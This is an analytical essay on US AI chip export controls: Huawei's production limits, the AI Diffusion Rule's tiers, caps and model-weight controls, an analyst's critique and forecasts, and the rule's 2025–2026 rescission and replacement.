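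A developer with enough chips may still be unable to train a model on them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI reports that it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and its largest systems cannot give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. But some Chinese developers have since begun training on domestic chips, according to Hugging Face.

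Harithas's upper figure of a million GPUs is much harder to defend because newer American chips are much faster. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined compute of 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s per chip. A cluster of one million such chips would have more than four times the compute of all the chips Huawei makes that year. China could therefore fall behind well before a single model needs the "millions" of chips that Harithas had in mind.

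Memory is the immediate limit on Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose data Harithas used for his counts, expected that Huawei could make millions of chips in one year and then run short of HBM in the next. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 use Chinese HBM. Others depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch estimates that it would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply that year.

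### A widening gap and Chinese self-sufficiency

McGuire concludes from such figures that the controls are working. In December 2025 he calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025, and four million by 2027, he found that its total compute would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

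Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, with the Ascend 960 due on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Somala and Bye took the new schedule into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) and still expected Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

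Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in annual output of computing power does not measure the gap between the United States and China, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and American laboratories also use chips from Google and others. Counting chips without weighting them by speed makes Chinese progress look faster than it is. In Epoch's figures, Nvidia sold 5.6 times as many chips as Huawei made in 2025 and will sell only 3.9 times as many in 2026.

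Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own more effectively. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that by June 2026 Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. Critics and supporters of the controls can both be right, because Huawei can win most of the Chinese market while China as a whole has far less compute than it wants.

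They disagree more directly about what renewed sales would achieve. Brookings argues that selling into China helps preserve American leadership, but Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that Washington can no longer restore Chinese dependence just by approving exports. The critics could reply that the controls had already weakened that dependence by then.

Analysts agree more about chipmaking equipment. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, accuses Washington of hastening China's rise with broad chip bans, but it wants to keep allied restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment, especially EUV. Harithas had set the same priority in his enforcement essay. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) pointed out that the restrictions still let allied companies service equipment at advanced Chinese factories. He said China probably could not keep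 its existing DUV machines running without ASML's help.

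## The AI Diffusion Rule and the countries in its middle tier

US officials wrote the AI Diffusion Rule because Chinese companies could still get or use American chips through third countries. In his February 2025 report, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas read the rule as an admission that Washington could not police every buyer. The rule would instead limit how many AI accelerators reached most of the world, leaving fewer to divert to China. He took the diversion problem seriously but thought the rule would turn friendly countries away from American technology.

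### Tiers, authorisations and model weights

The 18 countries in Tier 1 could import AI accelerators almost freely. They included Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe. Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal are NATO members but were not in Tier 1. Harithas infers that Washington also wanted partners whose export enforcement resembled its own. Tier 3 held China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under US arms embargoes, and BIS would deny export licenses for all of them by default. Nearly every other country was in Tier 2, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen.

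The rule loosened restrictions for some Tier 2 countries. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any controlled chip, but the rule let them buy limited quantities without one.

Companies that wanted to build large data centres in Tier 2 could ask BIS to vet them in advance. A company based in a Tier 1 country or the United States could apply to be a Universal Validated End User, a status that let it build in both tiers under a single approval. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in Tier 1 countries, counting the United States, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. An American company with a million accelerators could have placed up to about 70,000 in Malaysia.

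Harithas pointed out that the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and Tier 1 as a whole had more than three-quarters. But the limits applied to each company separately, so they could still hurt a company with unusual plans. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thought would probably put the company over the 7 percent limit.

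Companies based in Tier 2 could apply to become National Validated End Users. They needed approval from four federal departments, which strongly encouraged them to get an assurance from their own government first. They also had to show they were removing Chinese suppliers. An approved company could install up to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that. This ceiling applied to each company in each country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

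The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run a copy of it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and would normally refuse one outside Tier 1. The rule exempted models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would cover fewer closed models as open ones improved.

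### The shrinking cap

Without an approved company, a Tier 2 country could import chips with the combined compute of 49,901 H100s through 2027. BIS set the cap at about 790 million TPP, the measure used in its earlier chip rules. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Harithas converted the main limits into newer Nvidia chips and then into a hypothetical chip of 2027:

| Chip | Country allocation | Small purchases without a licence | Approved Tier 2 company, end of 2027 |
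|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,000 | 1,700 | 319,874 |
| B200 | 21,988 | 742 | 140,666 |
| GB300 | 13,193 | 449 | 84,400 |
| Chip of 2027 | 6,373 | 217 | 40,773 |

The first two conversions use processing scores from SemiAnalysis, by which a GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s. The last one uses Epoch AI's finding that the performance of AI hardware has doubled every 1.9 years:

13,193 ÷ 2^(2 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 13,193 ÷ 2.07 ≈ 6,373

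This assumes two full years of progress after the GB300 at the historical average rate. It also assumes that the best new chip improves as fast as hardware in general. Harithas acknowledges that Nvidia's next products could arrive sooner or later, and be better or worse, than the trend implies.

He describes the falling numbers as a limit on "the compute available to T2 nations", but every row of the table represents the same amount of compute. The 6,373 chips listed for 2027 would provide as much as 50,000 H100s. A country at its cap would fall behind only countries that could keep buying. It could even train better models each year, because developers keep finding ways to use less compute. Egan (2025), in the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, says the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that took the whole allocation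 to train in January 2025 would need about one twenty-third of it by the end of 2027.

The cap also allowed a country enough chips to train a model at the rule's own frontier threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach that threshold in about 58 days. Harithas says that Tier 2 countries would probably lack the domestic compute to pass it. That is likely if many companies share the chips, but a government could have passed it by using all of them to train one large model.

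A country could also import more than its allocation. The licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s applied to each buyer and, according to Morrison Foerster, renewed every calendar year. Ten companies using it fully from 2025 to 2027 would have imported about 51,000 H100 equivalents, slightly more than the country's allocation, and none of these chips would have counted towards that allocation. Approved companies could import many more.

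Harithas wrongly describes 100,000 H100s as three times the capacity of xAI's Memphis cluster, the largest in the United States in 2024. *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts that cluster at about 100,000 chips, and the news article Harithas links to for his claim has the figure of 100,000 H100s in its web address. An approved Tier 2 company could therefore at most have matched the cluster in its first year.

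### Dependence on American cloud companies

In the short run, Harithas expected the rule to work much as its designers intended. Tier 2 countries had no good alternative to American chips, since Huawei's were well behind Nvidia's and China needed all the chips it could make. Malaysia is his main example. Its data-centre capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 megawatts by 2027, with nearly half designed for the newest Nvidia accelerators. Malaysia's whole allocation under the rule would have used about 75 megawatts, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100 including servers and cooling.

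A Malaysian operator borrows heavily to build such a site and counts on getting tenants quickly. If BIS takes months to approve it as a National Validated End User, the loan payments start before the chips arrive. Filling the racks with older chips would waste the expensive power and cooling equipment. The safest choice is to lease the building to an American cloud company that already has universal approval. Local customers then build their software on that company's services and Nvidia's programming tools, and leaving becomes more expensive each year.

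Harithas recognises that the 7 percent limit weakens this account, because it also restricted how much space American companies could take in Malaysia. Some sites might have found no tenant. He expected Australia to gain most from the displaced demand, since it was in Tier 1, had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity and already had operators that built for large cloud companies.

Harithas reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Some of the business that Malaysia stood to lose therefore came from Chinese companies using American chips, which the rule was meant to stop.

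### Drift towards other suppliers

Harithas thought dependence would eventually lead some Tier 2 countries to attempt a "Third Way" by pooling their compute and developing modest chips of their own. The chips would not match Nvidia's but might be good enough for industrial uses. Analysts usually assumed that these countries would either seek promotion to Tier 1 or move towards China. He compared the rule to the American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, which are often credited with starting China's push for self-sufficiency in 2019.

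A common reply was that few of these countries would ever have trained a leading model anyway. Harithas answers that being unlikely to train one is different from being forbidden to try, and that governments would resent a public ranking that put them permanently behind. This is a good argument about diplomacy, but resentful countries would still need a way to make chips. He suggests that Tier 2 countries could design accelerators with RISC-V, an open standard for processors, and manufacture them in their existing factories. The most capable contract chipmaker, TSMC, is in Taiwan, a Tier 1 member that BIS already regulates closely. A Tier 2 chip would therefore have to use older manufacturing processes or depend on a supplier that the US can regulate.

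The software route was easier because the rule exempted published weights, so a Tier 2 developer could avoid the export control by releasing its model openly. But Harithas argued that a developer renting compute abroad could not prove before training that it would publish the result, so a cautious cloud company might turn it away. He thought it more likely that developers would build on existing open models, many of them Chinese, and work on making them cheaper to run. China would then gain influence without having to export any chips.

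### The case for the rule

The rule's defenders thought the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, infers that officials wanted to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. On this view, Harithas's short-run prediction is the reason to act, because conditions on Chinese equipment and security are easiest to impose when buyers have no other supplier.

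The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), arguing that export controls on advanced chips were essential to national security. In its full submission, Anthropic said the framework would keep China from getting powerful AI infrastructure and let the United States set standards for the technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also had a commercial interest in limiting their compute.

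A separate argument for the limits on American companies was that they build data centres where power is cheap and permits are quick, so without some restriction the largest training clusters could move to the Gulf. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier training compute in the United States, and to require strong security at overseas sites. Even Egan, who favours promoting American compute abroad, wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies.

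These are strong reasons to control where the largest clusters go and who uses them, but weaker reasons to cap chip sales to Switzerland or Poland, where diversion is less of a concern and no one is likely to build the world's largest data centre. Harithas's criticism is most persuasive for countries like these, although he spends more time on Malaysia and India.

### Harithas's recommendations

Harithas wanted to amend the rule but keep its basic structure. His main proposal was a Tier 2A for countries that had large AI investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get higher allocations and faster approvals. BIS could also revise the caps every year so that Tier 2 countries would not fall further behind as American projects grew.

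The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, also asked for easier access for selected partners in its comment to BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). But FDD would have selected them by how well they screened foreign investment, protected research and matched American export controls. This is a better test than one based on the size of a country's investments, which would favour places that had built data centres for Chinese tenants.

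Second, he recommended that the United States compete in open-source AI by giving vetted researchers from Tier 2 countries monitored access to computers at American universities. The United States could later certify open models that met security standards. University computers would help researchers but do little for a company choosing a free model for its products.

He also wanted BIS to track the TPP of installed chips automatically, with standard digital reports and early warnings of possible diversion. He thought the rule would free staff for this by reducing licence applications. That was doubtful, because BIS would also have had to vet data-centre companies and monitor caps for most of the world's countries.

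### The forecast and the rescission

Harithas thought it "more likely than not" that the Trump administration would adopt the rule and expand it. In his view, the rule suited an "America First" policy, continued the campaign to contain China and gave Washington something to bargain with. Rhodium Group also thought the rule fit the new administration's goals, but expected revisions because the rule intervened so heavily in the market.

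The administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Harithas had made much the same diplomatic objection three months earlier. He was right that the rule was politically damaging, but he misjudged how the administration would respond to it.

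BIS promised a replacement rule and told its staff not to enforce the old one in the meantime. It also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on American chips that might be used to train Chinese models, and on how to spot diversion. The old rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure which of its provisions still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence for advanced chips wherever the company was based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the loophole had ever existed.

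BIS did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until it issued the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of its authority over foreign-made advanced chips. The new rule has no general tiers or national caps. Its licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese companies applies above 12 million TPP of compute, or about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites.

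This was a large change in what BIS regulated. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The week before the rule appeared, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Investigators suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026).

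The new rule makes Harithas's forecast look somewhat better than it did in May 2025. BIS singled out five countries for new licence requirements, and his report had named four of them (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil) among those the old rule would hurt. The exemption for qualifying American companies again gives them an advantage over local operators. But the administration did not keep or expand the old rule, and it left most Tier 2 countries alone.

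### Malaysia, India and the Gulf states

Malaysia avoided the caps but now faces restrictions aimed more directly at its Chinese business. By the estimate used above, 760 H100s need little more than one megawatt, while ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Harithas had wanted to move countries with large investments at risk into a better tier, but BIS put Malaysia on a short list of diversion risks.

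India did better, since it is not one of the five countries and its companies no longer face a national cap. Harithas had ranked it second among the countries the rule would hurt, citing about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity and a proposed Reliance Industries campus that could use that much by itself. But in *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, judged the caps to be far above the country's current demand. The two assessments differ because Harithas counted planned capacity. India could have bought all the chips it needed in 2025, but a 3-gigawatt campus would have needed many times India's allocation.

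Takshashila still welcomed the repeal, because the caps might have sent investment and skilled workers to Tier 1 countries. It also thought India's plan to develop its own GPUs by 2029 could be a response to American attempts at control. Harithas had predicted this kind of hedging, but Takshashila doubted that India could build such an industry quickly while relying on foreign software and machinery.

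The Gulf states moved closer to Washington. In May 2025 the administration announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, which would be at least ten times the number of H100s in the country's abandoned allocation. Saudi Arabia's agreements covered more than $80 billion of investment. In July, Egan noted that the two sides were still working out the details and security measures.

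Harithas had expected the Emirates to do well even under the old rule, since Emirati companies were well placed to win approval. The agreements support his view that access to chips affects which side a country leans towards. They also show how quickly a wealthy Tier 2 country would accept dependence on American suppliers if the terms were generous. But the November 2026 rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, so access still depends on decisions in Washington.

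### Chinese open-weight models

Harithas's prediction that the caps would push countries towards Chinese models is harder to test, because the caps never took effect. Countries had other good reasons to use these models. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the rule appeared and charged about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for a comparable model, according to Rhodium Group. Developers could also download R1 and run it themselves.

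By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, though they remained some months behind the strongest closed ones. How widely people use them is much less clear. One download may serve a single experiment or a whole company, and traffic on paid services doesn't include copies that people run privately. Even heavy use in Tier 2 countries would not prove that American restrictions caused it, since cheap, capable models also attract developers who can buy as many chips as they like.
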